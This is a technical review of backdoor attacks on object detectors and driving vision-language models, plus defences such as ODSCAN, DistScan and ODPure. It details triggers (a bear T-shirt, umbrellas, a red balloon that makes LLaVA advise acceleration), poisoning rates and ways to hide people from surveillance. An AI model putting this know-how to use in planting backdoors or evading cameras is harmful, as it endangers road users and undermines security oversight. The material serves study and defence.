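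On DINO, data poisoning hid 70% of signs with a real trigger and lowered clean mAP only from 59.3 to 56.3, while BadDet+ lowered it to 53.2. Dunnett and colleagues' conclusion that data poisoning is consistently unreliable for disappearance is therefore too strong for DINO. On COCO, data poisoning lowered DINO's clean mAP by 12 points and BadDet+ lowered it by 6. A buyer who compared the model with published results could notice either loss.

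### A mug in any part of the image

A trigger in a street scene can appear anywhere in the frame and face any direction. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photographed a mug from several sides and pasted the pictures into COCO images at varying sizes and positions. They trained the backdoor into DETR, an older closed-set detector that DINO builds on.

To test the effect of the trigger's position, they moved a 50-pixel-wide mug across each 640-pixel image in 50-pixel steps, using a randomly chosen view of the mug each time, and averaged the attack success rate over all positions. They compared the result with that of a backdoor trained with the trigger always in the top left corner.

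| Attack | Trained in one corner: ASR there | Trained in one corner: average over positions | DETOUR: average over positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label every object a person | 85.2% | 4.5% | 82.6% |
| Hide all objects of one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.4% |

Testing a trigger in only one position can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a backdoor's effectiveness. But the comparison favors DETOUR, because a trigger that stayed in one position during training is a weak baseline. Chan and colleagues had already trained and tested with random trigger positions in 2022, and their success rates barely changed.

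DETOUR's misclassification figure is also generous, because its formal definition counts an image as a success if one object is wrongly labelled. The attack needs a large share of the images to be poisoned, 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

These success rates come from pasted pictures of a real mug, and Liu and colleagues report average rates only for mugs 50 and 70 pixels wide. In a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a mug 10 centimetres wide spans 50 pixels only when it is about 1.1 metres away. At 10 metres, it would span between 5 and 6 pixels. The result is therefore more relevant to a robot at a workbench than to a car.

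### From closed-set to open-vocabulary detectors

Of the detectors in these studies, DINO is the best guide to an open-vocabulary model, because Grounding DINO shares much of its design. Both models match each object to a single query during training. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that this is why BadDet replaces the true label on DINO but leaves it on some predictions from FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which match several predictions to one object.

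If a developer tunes Grounding DINO on road signs with a fixed list of class names, poisoned annotations should work on it much as they do on DINO. Raj and Arora's experiments offer some support for this. They planted a backdoor by tuning Grounding DINO's weights, though they controlled the training and used digital triggers.

Blur, glare and distance should also affect open-vocabulary detectors, because they alter the image before any model receives it. The gap could shrink or grow, because broader pre-training might help a model recognise a faded trigger, or help it recognise the sign despite the trigger.

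A closed-set detector has one score for "stop sign", and BadDet+ pushes that score down. A user of an open-vocabulary detector can also prompt it with "red octagonal sign", and the closed-set results don't show whether the backdoor would hide the sign under that prompt. The wording may matter, because TrAP's ASR depended heavily on the exact class name.

The poisoning rates are also a bad guide to attacks on large datasets, because an attacker might be able to alter a quarter of a small tuning dataset but could hardly alter a quarter of Objects365 or a web-scale collection. Success on one detector family doesn't guarantee success on another. The BadDet+ penalty made misclassification attacks less effective on YOLOv5, so an attack that works on Grounding DINO may not work on YOLO-World.

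### Errors passed on through automatic labels

An open-vocabulary detector can affect a car even if it doesn't run in the car, because a developer can use it to label training data. The developer prompts it with terms such as "stop sign" or "cyclist" to draw boxes in recorded footage, then trains a smaller closed-set detector for the vehicle on those boxes. Other detectors already learn from machine-drawn boxes. For example, OWLv2 learned from boxes drawn by OWL-ViT.

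If the labelling model has a disappearance backdoor and some stop signs in the footage carry the trigger, the model draws no box around those signs, and the new detector learns to treat them as background. A misclassification backdoor would give them the wrong class. In both cases, the labelling model produces the same false annotations that Chan and colleagues wrote themselves. The triggers would also be real objects filmed on the road, so the new detector would learn them as they appear there.

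The attacker's main difficulty would be getting enough examples into the footage. Chan and colleagues usually poisoned 10% to 30% of the images. For sheep, a rarer class, they poisoned 1% and hid 37% of the triggered animals, compared with about 5% for a clean detector. In a collection of 100,000 frames, 1% is 1,000 frames. A car that films a sign for 5 seconds at 10 frames a second collects 50 frames, so it would have to pass marked signs 20 times. Those frames would also be near copies of one another, so the detector would probably learn less from them than from 1,000 separate scenes.

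An attacker could instead choose a trigger that is already common on streets, but the labelling model would then make many more mistakes, which someone might notice. Human reviewers would catch wrong labels more easily than missing ones, because they check the boxes on the screen and can overlook a sign that has none.

A developer could also use an open-vocabulary detector to search old footage for rare objects, such as ambulances, to train a new detector. A disappearance backdoor would leave ambulances with the trigger out of the results. This would do less damage than false labels, since the new detector could still learn from the ambulances without the trigger.

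*BadDreamer* (2026) demonstrates a related way for errors to spread by planting a backdoor in a video world model, which predicts the next few moments of a driving scene. The poisoned clips show first a yellow delivery rider and then a clear road, so the model learns to leave the rider out of its predictions. A separate module plans the car's path from those predictions, so the error spreads while the car is driving. The case for errors spreading through training, as in the labelling scenario, still rests on combining separate results.

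### A red balloon and advice to accelerate

In some research driving systems, such as DriveVLM, a vision-language model takes camera images and outputs a decision in words, such as "change lanes", which a conventional planner turns into steering and speed. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of fluorescent-ink triggers on traffic signs, notes that few researchers had tried physical backdoors on such models.

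Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe an early attempt in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They assume that a carmaker gets its model from a malicious supplier. They used image-editing software to add an object, such as a balloon or a football, to 3,000 street images, and rewrote the model's answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They also trained the model on the unedited images with normal answers. A model trained without these unedited images gave the dangerous advice for nearly every image, with or without the object.

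Ni and colleagues backdoored LLaVA-1.5 using digitally edited training images, and the backdoor also worked with real triggers. The model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time on 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. This is consistent with the idea that an everyday object with a familiar shape and colour is a more robust trigger than a small printed pattern.

The backdoor is less well hidden than the headline results suggest, because it can activate without its trigger. In the main test with a balloon trigger, LLaVA recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of images without a balloon, or about 40 false instructions an hour if a car consulted the model once a second. MiniGPT-4 gave no false instructions in the same test, and its backdoor worked on 79% of edited images.

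Further tuning on 3,000 clean images brought the success rate of a football trigger close to zero. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes about as much work as tuning a model themselves. For a carmaker that already records its own footage, tuning on 3,000 images does not seem like much extra work.

These tests measure the model's written answer to a single image, so they do not show whether the planner would carry out an instruction to accelerate towards a child, or whether a separate collision check would stop it.

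In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack on DriveVLM that needs two triggers together, graffiti on a wall and an instruction in another language. They added the graffiti with image-generation software and report a 90% success rate on the larger version of the model, with no false activations. The attacker would also need some control over the instruction's language, which the driver or the car's software normally chooses.

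### What lidar, radar, maps and tracking can correct

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. If a backdoor makes the camera's detector miss a pedestrian or a truck, the lidar still detects something solid in the road, and the car can brake without identifying it. Radar also detects most vehicles and measures their speed, but it gets weaker reflections from people.

Neither sensor helps much when the detector finds an object but mislabels it. An 80 km/h sign and a 110 km/h sign have the same shape, and an ambulance with Raj and Arora's imagined sticker is still the size of a van. Distance measurements therefore protect against collisions much better than against misread signs or a failure to give way.

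The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, a disappearance attack on the camera fails, but a trigger that creates a false pedestrian can stop the car on a motorway. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents that false stop but makes the disappearance attack dangerous again. The protection also shrinks if a single network processes camera and lidar data together, because poisoned training could make it ignore the lidar points as well.

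Maps cover some of the cases that lidar cannot. If the map records an 80 km/h limit and the camera reads 110, a car that obeys the lower limit would be safe from this attack, but it would still slow down for a false low limit. This defence is least useful for temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, which maps may not include.

Tracking software combines detections from successive frames, so it can correct occasional errors. If a backdoor hid a sign in 60% of frames, roughly the BadDet+ rate for FCOS with real triggers, and the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten consecutive frames would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. At DINO's rate of 85%, it would be 20%. The true figures are probably higher, because the trigger stays on the sign and neighbouring frames look alike.

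A tracker also helps because the trigger is harder to see from far away. Dunnett and colleagues left out pasted triggers less than 4 pixels wide, which excludes signs less than about 40 pixels across. A detector might recognise a sign before the camera can resolve the trigger, and stop detecting it only as the car gets closer. If the tracker kept the sign in memory until the car had passed it, the car would still stop.

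*FIGhost* also points out that a physical trigger affects every target once it is in place. A trigger on a road sign would affect every passing car with the same backdoored model, so the attacker cannot easily single out one victim. An operator that collected reports from its cars could look for a stop sign that is on the map but that many of the cars fail to detect.

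## Hiding people and objects from surveillance cameras

Disappearance attacks are the main worry in surveillance because a missed person can easily go unnoticed. Nobody has a list of the people who will walk past a security camera, whereas a road authority knows where its stop signs are and can notice when cars no longer report one. Researchers have tried several disappearance attacks on real video, using clothes and objects that anyone can buy, but all the detectors they tested were closed-set.

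### A blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, trained detectors to overlook anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, then drew boxes around everyone except the person in blue. Including the other colours made the detector react only to blue and the bear together. The first 502 images made up about 3% of the training data. They also added 50 images taken in poor light or from farther away.

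The table gives the percentage of video frames in which each detector drew no box matching the wearer at an IoU of 0.5.

| Setting | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoors (3 videos) | 1–2 m | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Corridor (1 video) | up to 5 m | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Open ground (5 videos) | up to 7 m | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Car park entrance (3 videos) | up to 8 m | 100 | 100 | 100 |
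| Busy basketball court (3 videos) | up to 10 m | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by at most 0.05 points. When five students took turns wearing the blue shirt, the detector missed only the student wearing it, so the bear alone did not hide anyone.

An intruder would probably do worse than these averages. The detectors found the wearer again whenever the bear was out of view, and they found all three people who walked down into the car park with their backs to the camera. Ma and colleagues exclude that video from the averages because the trigger was not visible, which is fair for measuring the backdoor, but many sites have cameras facing in more than one direction.

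An alarm may also need only a few frames to trigger. In one 8-second indoor video, filmed at 60 frames a second, YOLOv3 missed the wearer 88.6% of the time but still found them in about 55 frames, or nearly a second of footage. At the car park entrance, YOLOv3 never found the wearer.

Adding the 50 extra images raised the average share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer from 85.9% to 97.9%. On one basketball court video, the share rose from 58% to 100%. Ma and colleagues added these images to improve the attack in difficult conditions and measured the gain on the same videos, so 85.9% may be a better estimate of the attack's success at a site the attacker has not prepared for.

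Faster R-CNN largely resisted the poisoned images, missing the wearer in only 14.3% of frames. It trains on a random sample of background regions, which rarely includes the unlabelled person. When Ma and colleagues also manipulated the training, the rate rose to 94.0%. BadDet+ also found data poisoning weak against this detector in experiments on road signs.

The backdoor also kept much of its effect after fine-tuning. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CenterNet checkpoint on clean images to add elephants and stop signs to its classes, the attack's average success rate fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. On one outdoor video it fell to 52.6%, so the model would have detected the wearer about half the time.

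By comparison, a T-shirt printed with an adversarial patch hid its wearer from YOLOv2 64% of the time indoors and 47% outdoors in an earlier study, which used different footage.

Someone checking the training images could notice that one person had no bounding box. The same group's follow-up, *TransCAB* (2022), removes this clue by keeping the annotations correct. It comes with a public dataset of about 11,350 frames showing a T-shirt trigger, which defenders can also use.

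### People under umbrellas

A T-shirt trigger stops working when its wearer turns round, but an umbrella looks much the same from every side. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used the position of a person relative to an umbrella as the trigger, so any person and any umbrella will work. The detector misses the person if the top of the person's bounding box lies within the height of the umbrella's box and its sides lie within the umbrella box's width.

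The attacker in this scenario only labels images for someone else and cannot add or edit any. Zhao and colleagues found 1,779 suitable pictures of people under umbrellas among COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, and deleted those people's bounding boxes. They then tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with ordinary settings.

The umbrella stayed in place in six videos, filmed in indoor light, backlight, shade and strong sun. YOLOv3 failed to detect the person in 99.7% of frames, and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. In a video where the person turned a full circle, the failure rates were 100% and 96.5%. At distances of up to 17 metres, they were 98.3% and 96.4%.

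In three more videos, the umbrella moved in and out of the required position. The detectors missed the person about 95% to 96% of the time when it was in position, compared with 0.5% of frames on YOLOv3 and 1.6% on YOLOv8 when it was not. The out-of-position frames are a useful control because they show the same people holding the same umbrellas. However, an umbrella pulled low over someone's head could also hide them from an untampered detector, and the tables don't include rates for one.

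The attack worked reliably only when the arrangement appeared in more than 0.9% of the training images, which for COCO is over a thousand. An attacker therefore has to choose a common arrangement, which will also trigger the backdoor by accident. On the first rainy day, a camera with this backdoor would fail to detect most of the people in the street, and anyone watching the live video could see that they had no bounding boxes.

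The trigger probably also appears in ordinary test images. If it is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training images, about 75 of them show a person whom the detector is expected to miss. Averaging over 80 classes hides these misses, and YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell only from 68.9 to 68.6. An evaluator who measured accuracy separately on people with umbrellas would probably find the backdoor.

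### The step that removes overlapping boxes

Many detectors first draw several boxes around each object, then remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every other box whose overlap with it, measured by IoU, exceeds a cut-off. It repeats this with the most confident remaining box until every box has been kept or deleted.

Suppose a detector draws three boxes around a woman, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and one around a man beside her, with a score of 0.75. The woman's boxes overlap heavily, while the man's overlaps her 0.90 box with an IoU of 0.2. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, NMS keeps the 0.90 box, deletes her other two and keeps the man's. If the man steps behind her and the IoU rises to 0.6, NMS deletes his box too, even with no attacker involved.

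*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) turned this weakness into a backdoor. It trained detectors so that when two chosen kinds of object overlap, such as a person and a car, NMS removes the box of one of them. The attacker has to control the training, but afterwards the person only has to stand in the right place beside a car.

The attack made objects disappear in 82% to 88% of COCO cases on four versions of YOLO, and in 95% to 97% of PASCAL VOC cases. On clean images, mAP stayed within 0.6 points of that of untampered detectors. The COCO success rates in *Phantom*'s supplement are all multiples of 1/65, so Huo and colleagues probably measured them on only 65 cases. The difference between 83.1% and 87.7% would then amount to three cases.

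The supplement also shows the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians. In one example the detector misses the person, and in another it labels them a pizza. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is very sensitive to the size and position of the trigger object. This would be a serious limitation for someone using a parked car as the trigger while crossing a car park, because their overlap with the car changes with every step.

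They concluded that none of several gentler or more elaborate forms of NMS stops the attack, because all of them still compare overlapping boxes by confidence. Running NMS separately for each class, as much detection software does, should at least prevent a car's box from deleting a person's. But this would not help if training had also pushed the person's score below the detection threshold.

The attack does not work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR. Grounding DINO is based on DETR and also does not need NMS, so *Phantom* in its present form should not work on it. YOLO-World normally uses NMS and is a more likely target, though Huo and colleagues did not test it.

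### A basketball that disables the whole scene

The attacks so far hide one person or a few. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained backdoors that disable detection across the entire image, wherever the trigger is. Their "blinding" attack makes the detector treat everything as background, and their "sponge" attack fills the output with false boxes. Both require the attacker to control training.

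The table gives mAP on COCO. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard covering 1/64 of the image.

| Detector | Untampered, no trigger | Untampered, trigger | Blinding, trigger | Sponge, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

The chessboard alone lowers an untampered detector's score by about 3 or 4 points, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the drop. Without the trigger, the backdoored detectors scored 0.8 to 1.6 points below the untampered ones.

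The sponge attack also slows the detector down, because NMS has to compare a huge number of boxes. Zhang and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 7 to 10 times, but the effect was greater for YOLOv5 on fast hardware, where the time per image rose from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

This matters for a server that processes several cameras. At 5.1 milliseconds an image, one card can handle six cameras at 30 frames a second. If the trigger appears in front of just one of them, that camera creates 3.4 seconds of work every second, and the server would have to delay or drop frames from the other five. Zhang and colleagues did not test a shared server. Software that limits the number of boxes before NMS would reduce the delay.

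Zhang and colleagues also compared printed triggers with a real basketball, filming both at distances from 1 to 5 metres. Printed triggers worked in 27% to 38% of frames on average and never in the farthest zone. The basketball worked in 75% of frames overall and 40.5% in the farthest zone. However, it had an advantage in training, where they used many generated variations of a basketball instead of one fixed picture.

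Blinding the detector is more useful to an intruder than making it output many false boxes. The false boxes would prompt someone to check the system, but a lack of detections at night would attract no attention.

### Free-text search and text-prompted alarms

Surveillance companies already sell systems that accept descriptions in ordinary language. *Free-text search* (2026), from the large camera manufacturer Axis, describes one that lets an operator search recorded video for "a person in a red sweater". The camera detects a moving object and selects one cropped picture of it. A model on the server turns the picture into a vector, and the software ranks the stored pictures by how closely their vectors match the query's.

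This product resembles CLIP more than Grounding DINO, because it uses text only to help rank objects that the camera has already found. Axis says the model is open source, has more than 2.5 billion parameters, and was trained on billions of image-text pairs before being tuned on the company's own surveillance material. The experiments with poisoned web data therefore apply more directly to this product than to most open-vocabulary detectors. There seems to be no public report of a backdoor in it, and the tuning might have weakened any that existed.

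A backdoor in the search model could push a person far down the results, but only if the trigger were visible in the one picture the camera selected. A backdoor in the camera's detector could do more harm, because if the detector missed someone, the server might have no picture of them to search, whatever the query.

Axis also tells users that they can search for writing, as in "van with text Axis". A model that responds to writing may be vulnerable to the typographic attacks that mislead CLIP. Someone might be able to cause false search results by putting a few words on a jacket or a van, though this is untested.

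Alarms that use text prompts are at an earlier stage. *OVID* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user types the kinds of intruder to look for, such as "person" or "bus", and the restricted area, such as "road". The system draws boxes around the intruders, outlines the area and reports an intrusion if the two overlap by enough pixels.

Its accuracy was 32.8% over eight kinds of object in street images taken from a moving car, and 24.4% for actual intrusions. Han and colleagues show examples from fixed cameras but give no accuracy figures for them, because no labelled dataset exists for such cameras.

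They did not test backdoors. Their design would also let an attacker target the outline of the road. A trigger that made the outline disappear would suppress every alarm there, even if all the bounding boxes were correct. At the current accuracy, an operator would also struggle to tell a miss caused by a trigger from an ordinary one.

### What differs from driving

A security camera usually keeps the same view for years, whereas a car approaches a sign from a new position each time. An attacker can therefore visit the camera's site, note the angle, distance and lighting, and prepare training images to match. The increase from 58% to 100% on Ma and colleagues' basketball court suggests how much this preparation can help. The attacker can also choose a route that keeps the trigger facing the camera.

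If a car's object detector misses an obstacle, lidar may still detect it, and a collision at least reveals the failure. A missed intruder may leave no trace if the surveillance system records only when its detector finds something. If the system records continuously, the person is still on the video, where a guard can see them. An operator with door logs or motion sensors could check for missed people by comparing that data with the detector's count, without knowing the trigger.

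One supplier's model can run at thousands of sites, so the same shirt could work at all of them. It would also work for anyone else who bought it, which makes discovery more likely. Axis' software contacts the company once a week to check whether its models need updating, and search stops working if it cannot connect. Such a system can quickly replace a backdoored model, but it could also spread a compromised update just as quickly.

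False detections can also implicate someone. In another version of their attack, Zhao and colleagues made detectors label people under umbrellas as stop signs in over 99% of frames when the umbrella stayed in place. An attacker who chose "weapon" as the target class and a company's uniform as the trigger could make the company's staff set off alarms. The risk is greatest where guards or police act on an alert before anyone checks the picture, because a guard who looks at it can reject a false alarm.

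### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attack. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that measures should address. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, so the term covers a backdoored checkpoint.

The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the measures only have to suit the risks and circumstances. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test for triggers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* places the duty on the provider of the high-risk system. A company that builds a downloaded detector into its product therefore has to consider backdoors that someone else may have planted.

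Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, detecting people for border control, monitoring workers' behaviour and watching for cheating in exams. The list also includes safety components of road traffic, water and power systems, which might cover a detector used to guard a substation. It generally doesn't include an ordinary intruder alarm in a shop or warehouse, or a search for a red sweater, unless it forms part of a listed use. Article 15 would apply to a border camera that overlooked the blue T-shirt, but probably not to a shop's camera with the same detector.

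These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the cybersecurity of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, in practice the very largest. The publisher of a small open-source detector would probably have no cybersecurity duty under it, so the company that put the detector in a camera would have to find the backdoor itself.

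## Detecting and removing backdoors in detectors

A company that receives a finished detector normally has no pictures of the trigger, so it cannot measure how the detector responds to it. Two methods test the model without such pictures. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) searches the model for a pattern that acts like a trigger. DistScan, from *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looks for side effects of a backdoor on ordinary images. Two other methods leave the model alone and examine each image as it arrives. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to destroy any trigger in the image. TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tries to flag images that contain one.

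| Method | What the defender needs | What it produces | Detectors tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODSCAN | Model weights, about 20 clean images per class | A verdict on the model and a reconstructed trigger | SSD, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, DETR |
| DistScan | Raw predictions, a few hundred clean images, class frequencies of the training data | A verdict on the model | YOLOv5, YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, DETR |
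| ODPure | Final predictions | Corrected boxes for one image | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN |
| TRACE | Final predictions, public background and reference pictures | A verdict on one image | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, DETR |

None of the four groups tested Grounding DINO, GLIP or YOLO-World. Raj and Arora tried defences on Grounding DINO, but only blanking or masking parts of the image and rewording the prompt. How well the four methods would work on an open-vocabulary detector can therefore only be inferred. The results on DETR are the most relevant, because Grounding DINO descends from it.

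### Reconstructing the trigger

ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch. It first estimates which classes the backdoor involves. For each class, it pastes random patches on or near objects of that class and records the model's average probability for every other class. In one backdoored model, the trigger turned horses into bears, and random patches on horses were enough to make "bear" the second most likely class. ODSCAN keeps the five pairs of source and target class with the highest average probabilities.

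For each pair, it then optimises a patch, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, adjusting both the colours and the outline. The difficulty is that SSD, for example, produces 8,732 candidate boxes per image, and most of them will never show the target class. After a warm-up that treats all boxes alike, ODSCAN minimises:

L = Σ sᵢ · pᵢ · CEᵢ

CEᵢ is the usual classification loss for box i with the target class as its label, and pᵢ is the probability the detector already assigns to that class for the box. The sign sᵢ is +1 for boxes on the source object and −1 for the rest. A box with a probability of 0.4 counts 40 times as much as one with 0.01, so the search concentrates on boxes that are starting to change.

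Finally, ODSCAN has to rule out ordinary adversarial patches, since its search can find patches that fool a clean model on more than half of the images. It flags a model only if the patch works on at least 60% of images and the false label has a confidence of at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues set both cut-offs using models they knew to be clean or backdoored.

ODSCAN detected 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones in a test on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US research agency IARPA. It classified 95% of the models correctly, compared with 62% for the best of four methods adapted from image classification. A scan took about 7 minutes on average, while three of those four methods took about 50 hours.

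About half of the TrojAI models have backdoors, so results on them understate how much false alarms would matter in practice. If only 1 in 100 downloaded detectors had a backdoor, the same error rates would produce about six false alarms for every real detection. A positive result would justify investigating the model further, but not accusing its supplier.

ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger is a patch. When the trigger was a random pattern spread over the whole image, ODSCAN's reconstruction worked on only 10% of images, and ODSCAN missed the backdoor. Removing the limit on the patch's outline raised the rate to 100%, but an auditor would have to know to do that. Even then, ODSCAN searches for one pattern that works on every image, so it would probably miss IAG, which makes a new pattern for each image.

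Reconstructing the trigger also helps to remove the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues pasted the recovered trigger onto clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the models further. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero for three kinds of attack on SSD and Faster R-CNN. Further training without the trigger worked against only one of the three attacks, which is consistent with the poor results of plain retraining against IAG. The repaired models had only five classes.

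### How many class pairs there are to search

A misclassification backdoor can turn any of N classes into any of the other N − 1, so an auditor faces N(N − 1) possible pairs. COCO has 80 classes and therefore 6,320 pairs, while LVIS, a dataset with many rare objects, has 1,203 classes and 1,446,006 pairs. An open-vocabulary detector accepts free text as class names, so the number of possible pairs has no limit.

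ODSCAN runs its slow optimisation on only five class pairs, or 1 in 1,264 for COCO and about 1 in 289,000 for LVIS. To choose those pairs, it still has to paste patches onto objects of every class. Each run of the model gives the probabilities for all target classes at once, so this work grows with N rather than N². The default of 30 samples per class requires 2,400 samples for COCO and 36,090 for LVIS. Cheng and colleagues describe this selection step as reducing the search to a constant size, which is true of the optimisation but not of the selection.

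Fifteen times as much work is feasible, but the ranking is a bigger problem. In a test on 36 backdoored models, the top five pairs included the right one for 35 models, but those models came from a set of synthetic street scenes with few classes each. In an open vocabulary, pairs of harmless near-synonyms could fill all five places. A clean detector should give "coach" a high score on a bus, and "buses" a higher one, so these pairs would outrank the attacker's pair.

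A buyer can limit the search to the names in their own prompt. Bob, the user in Raj and Arora's scenario, has five kinds of vehicle to detect, so he needs 20 searches for misclassification (one for each ordered pair), five for disappearance and five for generation. He can feasibly run all 30. He should use the exact wording of his prompt, because the TrAP backdoor almost stopped working when "Bus" became "A Bus". The search would not cover names he adds later.

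ODSCAN's loss would also need to change for Grounding DINO. It treats disappearance as a change to a "background" class, which Grounding DINO doesn't have, so the search would have to lower the object's word scores instead.

Adversarial patches could also cause more false alarms here. Liang and colleagues made patches that worked on an untampered Grounding DINO Tiny often enough to exceed ODSCAN's 60% cut-off, although the patches were larger than most triggers. An auditor checking a tuned detector can use the public release it was tuned from as a control. If the same search succeeds equally well on both, the patch is not evidence of tampering.

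### Shifts in the raw predictions

DistScan looks for a backdoor's effects on images without the trigger. Wang and colleagues observed that a clean detector's raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression, contain classes in about the same proportions as the training data. Backdoor training disturbs these proportions. For instance, an attack that makes the model label every object as a person also makes it predict people slightly too often in clean images.

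The test runs the detector on clean images, keeps every raw prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005 and counts the predictions for each class. It then compares the resulting shares P with the shares Q in the training data, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no class in common. An invented example with three classes shows how it behaves:

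| | Car | Person | Bus | Divergence from training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Clean detector | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.0004 |
| Detector with a backdoor towards "bus" | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.047 |

A detector whose divergence exceeds a chosen threshold counts as backdoored.

Wang and colleagues trained 288 models for their main test. They used three attacks that affect the whole scene: BadDet's global misclassification, and the blinding and sponge attacks from *Detector Collapse*. DistScan caught 94% of the backdoored models and produced one false alarm, for an average accuracy of 97%.

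These figures are probably optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they were testing. They apparently chose a separate threshold for each attack, because the clean COCO models for YOLOv5 produced a false alarm in the blinding test but none in the other two, which could not happen with a single threshold. A buyer who does not know which attack to expect could not do this. An appendix describes how to set the threshold from clean models alone, but this requires comparable clean models. Each setting also had only 18 clean models, so even zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

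The test is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%.

Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.87 on attacks that affect single objects and on two more detectors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

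In the same experiments, ODSCAN caught none of the backdoored models in the main test, including those with global misclassification, for which Cheng and colleagues had reported detection rates of 90% to 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ODSCAN expecting a specific source class and a solid-coloured patch. The claim about solid-coloured patches is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which ODSCAN reconstructed a traffic sign and a hollow circle. The two studies used different datasets, triggers and trained models. Either group's result could depend on its set-up, so a buyer can't assume that ODSCAN's TrojAI results carry over to another collection of models.

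DistScan has no fixed reference point when the vocabulary is open. Grounding DINO learned from phrases and captions as well as class labels, so there is no single table of class frequencies. The user's prompt also determines which classes can be predicted, and adding "van" would shift some predictions from "car" to "van". Grounding DINO's 900 raw boxes are still available.

Bob knows how often each class appears in his own training images. But a tuned detector keeps some of what it learned in pre-training, so even a clean detector's predictions might not match those frequencies. He could compare the tuned detector's predictions with those of the public release on the same images and prompt, though he would still need a few clean tuned detectors to learn how large a shift is normal.

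### Damaging and repairing the image

ODPure assumes that a trigger is more fragile than a real object. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and snow at three strengths. DiffBIR, an image-restoration model that has learned what photographs normally look like, then repairs each copy. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies, and ODPure pools the predicted boxes.

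It groups boxes of the same class using the distance:

D = (1 − IoU) + d

Here d is the distance between the boxes' centres, scaled to between 0 and 1. Two boxes with an IoU of 0.7 and d = 0.02 are 0.32 apart, which is within the limit of 0.5. A group needs about ten boxes to survive, and ODPure outputs the most confident box from each surviving group. An object therefore has to appear in roughly 10 of the 45 copies, well short of a majority. The low threshold helps recover hidden objects, but it also lets through any false box that remains in that many copies.

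The table gives attack success rates on COCO in percent, before and after the defence.

| Attack | Detector | Chessboard trigger | Poké Ball sticker | Plain white square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.4 → 31.1 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 91.9 → 16.3 | 90.9 → 34.9 | 91.1 → 70.9 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
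| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
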